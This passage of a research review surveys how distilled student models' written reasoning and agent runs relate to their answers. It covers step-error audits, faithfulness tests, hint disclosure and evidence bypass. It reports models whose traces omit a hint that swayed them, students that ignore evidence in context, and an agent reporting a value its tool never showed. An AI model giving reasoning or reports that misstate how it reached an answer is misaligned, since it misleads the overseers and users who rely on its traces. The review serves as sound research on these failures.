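$$I=(s_{\text{both}}-s_{\text{task}})-(s_{\text{rehearsal}}-s_{\text{none}}).$$

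If their effects added up, $I$ would be 0. It is 62.4 points on BFCL, 26.6 on MedAgentBench and 15.2 on Reasoning Gym. A student that scored 8.5% had therefore learned a good deal about the tasks but couldn't express it in the test's format. This is the strongest evidence here that substance transfers, because the rehearsals contain almost no substance. On Reasoning Gym, they only involve copying an answer given in the instructions.

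The separation isn't perfect. The rehearsal runs came from a version of the student that had already trained on tasks in three harnesses, including the test harness, so habits from that training may have carried over into the runs. The effect also varies. On Reasoning Gym, direct training in the test harness was far better than the combination. When a 32-billion-parameter model generated the Reasoning Gym rehearsals, rehearsal alone recovered most of the attainable score, leaving little for task training to add.

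Training on one interface can also reduce a student's success with another. Training on BFCL tasks with only native function calls cut the student's success with a JSON format from 33.5% to 0.1%. Rehearsal with native calls cut it to 0.0%, even though it taught the student almost nothing about the tasks. The loss in these experiments covered the whole run, including the harness's messages, which may have made the students more dependent on one format than they would have been with observation masking. Training on all three harnesses at once prevented this drop, and the student scored 60.2% with native calls and 50.2% with JSON.

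Lee and colleagues' results make it likely that Kang and colleagues' students learned something about both planning and tool calls. But the gain can't be divided between the two, because a student that can't write a valid call gets no credit for a good plan.

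## Whether the steps a distilled model writes are correct

Most of the experiments so far scored students on their final answers. A student can answer more questions correctly and still write false statements in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who reads its traces or trains another model on them.

A wrong step can still be faithful. The run with the false 700% price rise, for example, may describe exactly how the agent reached 700 dollars. But if a student model writes that 100 dollars bought 5 shares, that each is now worth 70 dollars, and that the answer is 700 dollars, the answer can't have come from the written calculation, which gives 350 dollars. A wrong step before a right answer doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful, but it is a reason to doubt that the trace shows how the model reached the answer, especially if the answer depended on that step.

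### A medical student model before and after distillation

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) audited the steps of one student model before and after distillation. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, working alone and without tools, and the student was Qwen3-8B. The questions were multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA-USMLE. Choosing the right option is weak evidence that the symptoms, mechanisms and exclusions in a trace are correct.

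The training set has two traces from the teacher for each of 10,178 questions, and the researchers kept only traces that ended in the right answer. When the teacher kept failing, they showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. Traces written this way made up 870 of the 20,356 in the training set (4.3%).

Each model answered each of 1,273 new questions 64 times, and its most common answer to a question counted as its final answer. Distillation raised accuracy on this measure from 74.7% to 84.1%. With a single answer per question, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%.

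The audit used the first of the 64 traces for each question. Software split it into steps at numbered lines, or at paragraphs if there were no numbers. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged each step in isolation. It saw the question, the options, the correct answer and that one step, and its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence. It labelled the step correct, wrong or uncertain, which gives

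$$\text{step-error rate}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}+n_{\text{correct}}}.$$

The error rate rose from 30.6% before distillation to 50.3% after it. The teacher's traces on the test questions had an error rate of 17.3%, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's rate. In one example, both versions of the student chose the right option, but the distilled one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

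The distilled student wrote fewer steps in total but more wrong ones. Based on Kimi's labels, wrong steps rose from about 2.4 per question before distillation to 3.2 after, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2.

Answers could improve at the same time because a small shift in votes can change which of the four options wins. The correct option's average share of the 64 answers rose from 71.4% to 76.2%. Distillation changed the result of the vote from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the runner-up before distillation.

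Keeping only the traces that reach the correct answer would not remove the problem. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly in the audited trace, the step-error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who trained another model on only the distilled student's correctly answered traces would therefore pass on many false medical claims.

The answer-conditioned traces account for about a quarter of the increase, and most of it came from traces that the teacher wrote without seeing the answer. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without the answer-conditioned traces and audited it on 500 questions, the average increase per question was 11.8 percentage points, compared with 16.0 for the original distilled student. A student of a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, had a step-error rate of only 41.1%, although 11.0% of its training traces were answer-conditioned.

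The student might also have learned to pick an answer first and invent support for it. To test this, the researchers measured the probability each version gave its eventual answer before writing any reasoning. The average fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation, which counts against that explanation.

### Why the increase is firmer than the rates

A language model that judges steps makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it flags a fraction $s$ of the wrong steps and a fraction $f$ of the correct ones. If the true error rate is $e$, the measured rate is

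$$m=s\,e+f\,(1-e),$$

and the measured change is

$$m_{\text{after}}-m_{\text{before}}=(s-f)\,(e_{\text{after}}-e_{\text{before}}).$$

With invented values of $s=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, a true rise from 20% to 40% would be measured as a rise from 32% to 44%. Both measured rates are too high and the increase is too small, but its direction is right if the judge is better than chance and treats both versions of the student alike.

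The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. With the same prompt, GLM-4-32B flagged 9.7% of the original student's steps and 17.3% of the distilled student's. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the two versions on the same questions and don't treat 50.3% as the true share of wrong steps. The rate per question rose by an average of 16.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

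The assumption that the judge treats both versions of the student equally needed more checking, because the original tends to number its steps while the distilled one writes smoother prose. The increase was 18.6 points when Kimi rewrote each version's steps in the other's style, 13.4 when software split both sets of traces into sentences, and 14.2 when the judge didn't see the correct answer. Style, step boundaries and the answer key therefore can't explain most of the increase.

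The smaller judges agree on the direction, but their results are weaker evidence than this agreement suggests, because GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B left more than half of the steps unlabeled. If every unlabeled step counts as correct, their measured increases shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points.

The clinicians' check is more convincing. Two clinical experts independently labelled 450 steps, 150 each from the teacher and the two versions of the student, without knowing which model had written them or how Kimi had judged them. After weighting to match the full set of traces, the student's error rate rose between versions from 22.8% to 35.8% by one expert's labels and from 23.7% to 36.6% by the other's. Both found far fewer errors in the teacher's steps (4.4% and 8.3%). The experts disagreed on 18.4% of the steps, but both found an increase of about 13 points in the student's error rate.

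### Larger students, a weaker student and other subjects

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other student models and tests. The table gives percentages, with accuracy based on one answer per question. The first five rows are based on 500 MedQA questions each. The MedMCQA and MedBullets5 rows show results for the MedQA-trained student on other medical questions, and the last two rows show results for students trained on mathematics and science.

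| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step errors before | Step errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6 | 59.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 |
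| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 65.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.6 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6 | 94.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

Larger students had the same problem to a lesser degree. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy, seems to have improved on both counts. The researchers suggest that a weak student gains medical competence from the traces, while a capable one learns to write like an expert but lacks the knowledge to get each claim right. But Kimi rated 14.9% of the distilled Mistral's steps as uncertain, compared with 0.1% before distillation. If all of those steps were wrong, Mistral's error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

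*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a contrary medical result for a different student model. The study extracted the medical claim in each step and compared it with textbook passages. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Base on medical reasoning traces raised the share of steps that agreed with the textbooks from 49.7% to 63.4%. That model had not been instruction-tuned, so it may have had more to learn from the traces, as Mistral did. The steps also became less informative, meaning that each one, on average, did less to help another model predict the correct answer.

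*MedCaseReasoning* (2025) also reports that students improved when fine-tuned on reasoning from clinical case reports. They made more correct diagnoses and covered more of the reasons in those reports. This doesn't contradict the audit, because students that cover more of the right reasons may still add false ones, but it suggests that the source of the reasoning matters.

Outside medicine, the step-error rate showed no clear change on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. It fell slightly over all steps but rose by 1.1 points when averaged by question. The original student already answered 92.6% of the questions correctly, and the short explanations are closely tied to the answers.

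Jiang and colleagues find that a student's steps can get worse without a drop in accuracy. They treat GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a limit on this finding because the teacher's steps there had more errors than the original student's (8.8% against 6.7%). But the student's step errors also rose on GSM8K after distillation, with almost no change in accuracy. The result therefore limits their explanation, which assumes that the teacher makes fewer step errors than the student, more than it limits the finding itself.

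### What a judge of isolated steps can miss

Showing the judge one step at a time keeps a persuasive trace from influencing its view of a false claim, but it also removes context needed to catch some errors. In the stock example, "each share is now worth 70 dollars, so the total is 700 dollars" looks correct to a judge that has the correct answer, even if the previous step said that the investor had 5 shares. The judge also can't tell whether a later step corrects the mistake or whether the answer depended on the claim. A step with five true claims and one false one counts as wrong, just like a step that is entirely false.

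*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a reasoning error undermines the argument for a correct answer. The researchers collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from three frontier models. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a reasoning error. Eight of these errors were either in exploratory work or repaired by the model, seven concerned side claims, seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the requested answer, and two undermined the argument for the answer. A step-error rate can therefore overstate how often a trace's main argument fails, though it can still be a fair measure of how safe the trace is to reuse.

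Even experts find it hard to say where an argument first goes wrong. In the same study, physicists' labels and those from a debate between two language models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a trace had an error. When both labels marked a first faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time.

Giving a judging model the correct answer can make it seem better at checking reasoning than it is. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, eight judging models caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty traces with wrong answers when they had the correct answer, but no more of the 24 faulty traces with correct answers. When the researchers told seven of the models that a trace's wrong answer was correct, the share of these faulty traces they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the correct answer.

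Those judges read whole traces, so the effect may differ for isolated steps. If Kimi had the same bias in the medical audit, it would probably have favoured the distilled student, which gave more correct answers. The increase also remained when both versions answered correctly and when Kimi didn't see the answer.

### Arithmetic traces that software can check exactly

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided judges by using iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. A problem might state how many animals live in each habitat and how many organs each animal has, and the model must find the number of organs in one habitat. The generator specifies which quantities each step should use, so software can check a trace completely. The software tests whether the trace uses only names it has defined, takes the right inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic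 right and ends with the requested quantity.

The researchers trained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than any in training. The third and fifth columns are calculated from their published counts.

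| Operations | Correct answers (%) | Valid traces (%) | Correct answers with an invalid trace (%) | Invalid traces with a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 12.5 | 33 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 56.7 | 21.4 | 34 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 32 |

At the hardest level, 68% of the traces with correct answers were valid, compared with 42% of all traces. A correct answer was therefore still evidence of a valid trace, but it was much less reliable than at easier levels. The last column suggests that this happened because invalid traces became more common on harder problems, while about a third of them continued to reach the right answer.

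The test's design partly explains that rate of lucky answers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only 23 answers are possible, and a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. In one trace, the student needed the number of cells in a cheetah's organ but used the figure for a different organ. The cheetahs in the problem had none of the right organ, so the product was 0 either way.

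Checking only for broken equations would have missed many of these failures. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers were well formed and had no arithmetic errors, but didn't fit the problem. In 377 of these, a step used the wrong inputs, most often because two quantities happened to have the same value. This could also happen in the stock example if an agent looked up the wrong company and that company's 2010 price was also 10 dollars.

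Doubling the number of training steps raised the share of correct answers with valid traces at the hardest level only from 68% to 71%. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to large pretrained models, but the experiment shows that clean training traces don't guarantee valid ones on harder problems. The checker doesn't verify how a step combines its inputs, and it passed 109 traces with wrong answers at the hardest level.

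### Errors in an agent's steps

Jiang and colleagues checked the individual steps of their medical student model before and after distillation. No published study appears to have done the same for a student of a tool-using or multi-agent teacher. AgentArk's grader scored its students' traces for coherence and self-checking, but not for whether each step was correct.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), which classifies the errors distilled agents make over whole runs. A Qwen3-8B student trained on its teacher's runs repeated a failed action in 20% of its own runs, made a planning mistake in 11%, and stopped too early in 7%. When the teacher instead supplied responses to situations the student had reached, the student repeated a failed action in 9% of runs and made a planning mistake in 7%. These labels don't measure how many steps in a run were false.

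Some agent steps are easy to check because they are programs. Kang and colleagues found that their smaller distilled student models were less likely to write valid code. But code that runs can still calculate the wrong thing, as one student model's eigenvalue code did.

Results for search agents suggest that correct answers often follow flawed steps in agentic runs too. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested five agents trained by reinforcement learning or on preferences between steps, not by fine-tuning on a teacher's runs. Depending on the agent, 21.6% to 40.3% of runs with correct answers contained at least one flawed intermediate step. In a controlled comparison, this share was 40.3% when the preferred steps in training were chosen by final answer alone, and 26.8% when a model's judgement of each step was used as well. That model was trained on labels from QwQ-32B, which also graded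 the final runs by the same rules, so part of the improvement may come from matching QwQ-32B's judgements rather than from better steps.

Kim and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B's labels with those of Claude Opus 4.7. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches but only 0.12 for written thoughts. The sample had only 50 thoughts, and they are the part of a run that most resembles a medical trace, so an audit of agents would need human labels or a clearer standard.

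Ordinary small models also write flawed steps before correct answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Advani counts a trace as flawed when its average step score is below 0.8, so the percentages depend on that cutoff. Even so, an audit of distilled agents needs to measure flawed reasoning before training, since some of it may not come from distillation.

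An agent's step can also be wrong in ways that a medical claim can't. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) counts a step as wrong if the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, or repeats a failed action without really changing its strategy. It labels reasonable steps that make little progress as neutral, since exploring isn't an error. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) checks each thought against the evidence the agent has gathered so far and flags anything unsupported. This check would catch a student model that stated a share price before looking it up, even if the price was right.

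Tools could reduce the kind of error that Jiang and colleagues found if the student uses them when it should. *The Reasoning Trap* gives some reason to doubt that it will. In this 2025 study, reinforcement learning on tool use steadily improved a model's task performance but also made it more likely to hallucinate tool use when no suitable tool was available.

The medical finding probably applies most directly when a developer turns tool calls into prose, as Huang and colleagues did for mathematics, or keeps only the arguments from a debate. The student model must then supply every fact itself, as it did in the medical experiment. The problem that Puduppully and colleagues found could also occur in long runs, if the student has to take more steps than its training runs contained. Both points are inferences, because neither experiment involved an agent.

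*Gym-Anything* (2026), which tests agents in ordinary software, describes a run where a correct result hid a failure. An agent mistyped an input in an epidemiology statistics program, so the program displayed an incorrect result. The agent still reported the right value, which the program had never shown.

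## Whether the written steps and tool results determine the answer

The agent in the epidemiology program can't have taken its answer from its tool, though a reader of the run might assume it did. A distilled student's answer may also not come from the steps written before it. Researchers can work out how strongly the loss rewards using the trace, and they can change a trace to see whether the answer changes.

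### What the loss rewards

Suppose one student has memorised the stock question and gives "700" a probability of 0.99 before reading any steps, while another can only guess and gives it 0.01. The loss on the answer is minus the logarithm of that probability, and even a perfect trace can't save either student more than this:

$$-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01\qquad\text{(the student that has memorised the answer)}$$
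$$-\ln 0.01\approx 4.61\qquad\text{(the student that can only guess)}$$

The first student has almost no reason to use its trace. For a whole training set, the limit is

$$H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)\;\le\;H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Z$ the trace and $Y$ the answer. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer given the question alone, and $H(Y\mid X,Z)$ is the uncertainty given the trace as well. The left side is the most the trace can contribute, and it approaches zero as the answers become predictable from the questions. A pretrained model already tends to use what is in its context, so the student may still use its trace when the incentive is weak, but fine-tuning then does little to strengthen that tendency.

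A student model should have a stronger incentive to use tool results than written steps. A question about share prices doesn't contain the prices, so a student that can't recall them has to read the search result. However, *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that if each training question comes with only one document, a student could ignore the documents and still match the loss of any student that reads them, by memorising the answer to each question. Memorising thousands of answers is difficult and doesn't help with new questions, but a pretrained student already knows many facts and may be able to recall Apple's share price without reading the search result.

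Ignoring the tool becomes costly when the same question occurs with different results. Suppose half the runs for the stock question return a 2020 price of 70 dollars and half return 50. A student that ignores the search can at best give "700" a probability of $p$ and "500" a probability of $1-p$, so its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ln p+\ln(1-p)\big)\;\ge\;\ln 2\approx 0.69,$$

while a student that reads the result can reach 0. Kang and colleagues' teacher attempted each question once, so their training set has no such pairs.

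A student model may depend on the tool result but not on the thoughts around it. For example, the thought "now I can work out the value" is the same whether the tool returns a price of 70 or 50 dollars, so the code has to take the price from the tool result.

### Four tests on the stock question

Researchers have four main ways to test whether the steps in a trace matter. Applied to the chain of thought for the stock question, they look like this:

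| Test | What the researcher does | Result that suggests the steps matter | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stops the text after "10 shares" and asks for the answer | The student no longer answers 700 | The student may do the missing step silently, even if it normally reads that step |
| Edit a step | Changes 70 dollars to 50 and lets the student continue | The student answers 500 | The student may silently correct the error |
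| Plant a hint | Adds to the question that an adviser thinks the answer is 800 dollars | The student switches to 800 and its trace mentions the adviser | Influences other than the hint |
| Replace an internal state | Runs the student on a version with 50 dollars, then copies its internal activity at the price into the original run | The student answers 500 | Information that the student also keeps elsewhere |

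An edited step is hard to interpret because the student may silently correct it. In an agent's run, changing the price in a thought still leaves "70 dollars" in the search result above it. If the student still answers 700, it may be ignoring its thoughts, or it may have reread the search result, which is what a user would want. Changing the search result as well separates these cases. If the student still answers 700 when both give the price as 50 dollars, it is relying on its memory.

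Cutting, editing and replacing the text show whether it influences the answer, while the hint test shows whether the text discloses something else that influenced the answer. A trace can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a student might follow the adviser, write a false calculation that leads to 800 dollars, and then take its answer from that calculation. The calculation would influence the answer, but the trace would not disclose the adviser's influence.

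### When further steps stop changing the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence, asked for an immediate answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in it after sentence $i$. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

$$i^*=\arg\max_{i}\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

If confidence starts at 0.05 and then goes to 0.10, 0.93 and 0.95, the boundary is the second sentence.

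The paper tests three models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with both distillation and reinforcement learning, and Qwen distilled Qwen3-14B from its own larger models. The paper describes the third, Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, only as a reasoning model. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

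The text before the boundary clearly affects the answer, because the researchers kept only traces where the model answered wrongly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. Many of gpt-oss-20b's traces contained a confident guess that the model later revised, and these traces were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens against 306).

The researchers compared the two sides of the boundary by shifting some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% after it. When they altered half the numbers, the rates were 27% for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

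Altering half of the numbers in the later steps changed the answer in 28% of runs, so Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that these steps have little to no influence is too strong. Their comparison also favours that conclusion. When they altered the later part, the model could still rely on the intact earlier part, but when they altered the earlier part, they removed everything after it. Still, much of the later text consists of hedging and rechecking that rarely changes the answer.

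Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that the effect of a step can even be negative. They put an error into one step, removed the steps after it, and measured the margin $m$ by which the model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. Their score is

$$\text{NLDD}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

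The score is the percentage by which the margin falls, so a fall from 4 to 1 scores 75 and a rise from 4 to 6 scores −50. The three models were instruction-tuned, without reinforcement learning for reasoning or distillation from a reasoning model. A kind of text that is essential to one model can distract another. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.3, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B 20.6 and Gemma-2-9B −52.5. Gemma solved 99% of these puzzles, yet errors in its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer.

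Ye and colleagues also report that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through and then falls sharply. The position of the peak is less certain than the difference between models, because their score combines the effect of the error with the effect of removing the later steps. In the arithmetic problems, the peak came at step five of six, with only one step after it.

### Replacing a step inside the model

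Editing text creates a visible contradiction, and a model may react to that differently than it would to its own reasoning. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore compared editing the text with replacing the model's internal states on the same questions. Each prompt listed facts about invented words, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down every intermediate word. The model couldn't answer from memory, so these questions should favour reliance on the written steps.

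For each step, the researchers altered one fact so that the step led to a different word. They ran the model on the altered prompt, recorded its internal activity where it wrote the new word, and copied that activity into the original run. They count a step as load-bearing only if the final answer then changes to the exact word the altered fact implies. In the stock example, an answer of 500 would count, but 600 would not.

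Both models came from Qwen's own distillation of larger models. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the internal state produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for the same replacement at a random position. Editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2%. On matched cases, the gap between editing and replacement was 11.4 percentage points, and it was widest on the easiest questions (20.2 points with two facts, 6.6 with six). In Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 54.8% for replacement and 67.6% for editing.

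Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps, but part of the gap between the two tests may come from replacing internal states, which may understate it. When they replaced the internal state of the fact in the prompt, which the model needed, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. They also put the effect of the written steps at about 96% of this maximum, but 76.9 is 93% of 83. The true figure for Qwen3-4B probably lies between the results of the two tests, and both suggest that most of its written steps mattered on this task.

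The smaller model was less consistent, with its share of load-bearing steps falling from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six. The strict counting rule may explain part of the drop, because a weak model can use an altered step and then make a mistake later in the chain. But the answer changed to some other word in at most 19% of replacements, so such mistakes can't explain the whole drop.

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three of the models distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the researchers made the models answer without reasoning first, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 10 points for the distilled models and about 5 for R1. The distilled models therefore seem to depend on their traces more than R1 does.

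They also replaced internal states at the word where the trace states its conclusion, using pairs of questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. The effect reached about 0.5, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch to the other answer. This shows that the final answer partly copies the trace's conclusion. It doesn't show that the earlier steps produced that conclusion, because the researchers intervened only at the end.

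### Easy questions, hard questions and planted errors

How much a trace matters also depends on how hard the question is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, put an error into one step, deleted the rest and let the model continue. In the stock example, the text might now stop at "each share is now worth 50 dollars". The model could follow the error to 500, correct it openly, or answer 700 as if nothing had happened. These are the percentages of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer:

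| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction tuning | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction tuning | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation from R1 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma solved 86.5% of the GSM8K questions and 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of error doesn't explain the difference, since changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Among MMLU subjects, which all use the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. A model seems to rely on its text mainly when it would struggle without it, which fits the argument from the loss.

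The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the software sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer. In a random sample, human annotators found that 24% of BIG-Bench Hard continuations had followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The human figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the three tests stayed in the same order. The split between open and silent correction is much less reliable, because the share of correct answers that the judging model labelled as silent ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on its instructions.

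Jia and Mu attribute the distilled model's low rates to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained it only by fine-tuning on R1's outputs. If a habit of self-checking explains these rates, the model learned it from R1's traces. The rates may also be low because Jia and Mu edited the steps the model wrote after its main block of reasoning, when it may already have settled on an answer.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that editing inside the main block also leaves most answers intact. They tested nine reasoning models, about half of them distilled from R1. QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, and the rest were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, in most cases with reinforcement learning as well. They interrupted correct traces at five points with seven kinds of change, including a false fact, a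 wrong step, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most models reached the right answer in most of their eight continuations, and the smallest distilled model recovered least often.

The recovery was often visible in the trace. After a false statement about multiplying by 9, a distilled student with 14 billion parameters wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. A student that corrects a planted error in writing may still depend on the trace as a whole for its answer. Recovery was also more likely because all nine models could already solve the mathematics problems in this test.

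The most harmful change was a paraphrase that kept the content. Expressions of doubt made up 7.6% of sentences in the text that followed the paraphrase, compared with 15.3% in ordinary traces. The paraphrase also shortened most models' traces, in several cases by about 60%, and lowered accuracy more consistently than the false statements did. The wording of a trace can therefore affect an answer even when its argument stays the same. Rewriting traces into smooth prose before training might also remove expressions of doubt, although this experiment changed the traces only at test time.

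Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's interrupted trace. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model had written it. QwQ-32B recovered on about 97% of problems when it continued the trace of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled student. The student recovered on only 67% when it continued QwQ's trace, barely more than the 65% it reached with its own.

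### Hints that the trace leaves out

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. Developers had trained all 12 models with reinforcement learning, and some also with distillation or supervised fine-tuning. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by type of hint, averaging 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion and 35.5% when it tested consistency.

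These percentages depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases, and that when the hint was a user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes that a trace may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, so a simple keyword search can also mislead.

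The measured disclosure rate depends even more on which part of the output researchers check. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning blocks mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final responses did. A developer who trains a student on the final responses alone would leave out most of these mentions. A search found no hint tests on R1's distilled students, so it is unclear whether they inherit their teacher's habit of disclosing or omitting a hint's influence.

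### Better answers with less use of the evidence

Xu and colleagues tested whether distillation changes how a student uses evidence. The students were Qwen3 base models, which had only been through pretraining, and the teacher was a larger instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. Each student answered questions about a scientific paper in its context. The researchers then changed the fact that determined the answer, along with every sentence that depended on it, and asked again.

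They call it evidence bypass when a student answers the original question correctly and then gives the same answer after the change. These are the percentages for the 4-billion-parameter student on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers:

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, changed paper | Evidence bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
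| Answers alone | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's traces with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

Every kind of training improved the answers to the original questions but made the answers depend less on the paper. Ordinary fine-tuning on traces raised the bypass rate by 9.5 points, and on-policy distillation raised it by 15.7. Each student's rate covers only the questions it first answered correctly, so the rates come from slightly different sets of questions. But accuracy on the changed papers also fell, and it covers the same questions for every student.

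Changes that didn't change the answer had little effect, so the students hadn't simply become sensitive to unfamiliar text. When the researchers deleted all the evidence, the students correctly declined to answer 22.0% of the time before on-policy distillation and 14.4% of the time after it.

The student's prior knowledge seems to have a large effect on the bypass rate. Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly the untrained student preferred the original answer without seeing the paper. On-policy distillation raised the bypass rate by 5 points where this preference was weakest and by 20 points where it was strongest. If the student already favours the right answer, supporting that preference lowers the loss just as effectively as reading the paper.

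Two changes to training reduced the effect. When the teacher also received the exact passage that settled each question, the student's bypass rate fell to 14.8%, below the untrained student's, and its accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the changed ones. Training on pairs of papers with different answers, with a penalty for preferring the wrong answer of the two, gave a smaller improvement, with a bypass rate of 25.9%. The calculation with 70 and 50 dollars suggests this second method.

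A paper in the context plays much the same role as a tool result, so these findings are a warning for agent distillation. They aren't a direct test of it, because the students didn't search, run code or train on recorded runs.

### Whether an agent's thoughts determine its actions

A search also found no causal tests on student models trained on a workflow's recorded runs. The closest was a perturbation check in Structured Agent Distillation, a training method for agents. Studies of other agents suggest that the link between a thought and the next action can range from very strong to almost absent.

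Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after every sentence of reasoning and asked for a decision. They used four Qwen3 models, which Qwen distilled from larger ones, and gpt-oss-20b. The table shows how often the decision stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end, as a range across models and settings:

| Decision | Traces in which it never changed (%) |
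|---|---|
| Which tool to use | 87.3–99.0 |
| What to search for | 53.5–88.4 |
| Multiple-choice answer | 50.3–67.9 |
| Numerical answer | 8.0–31.2 |

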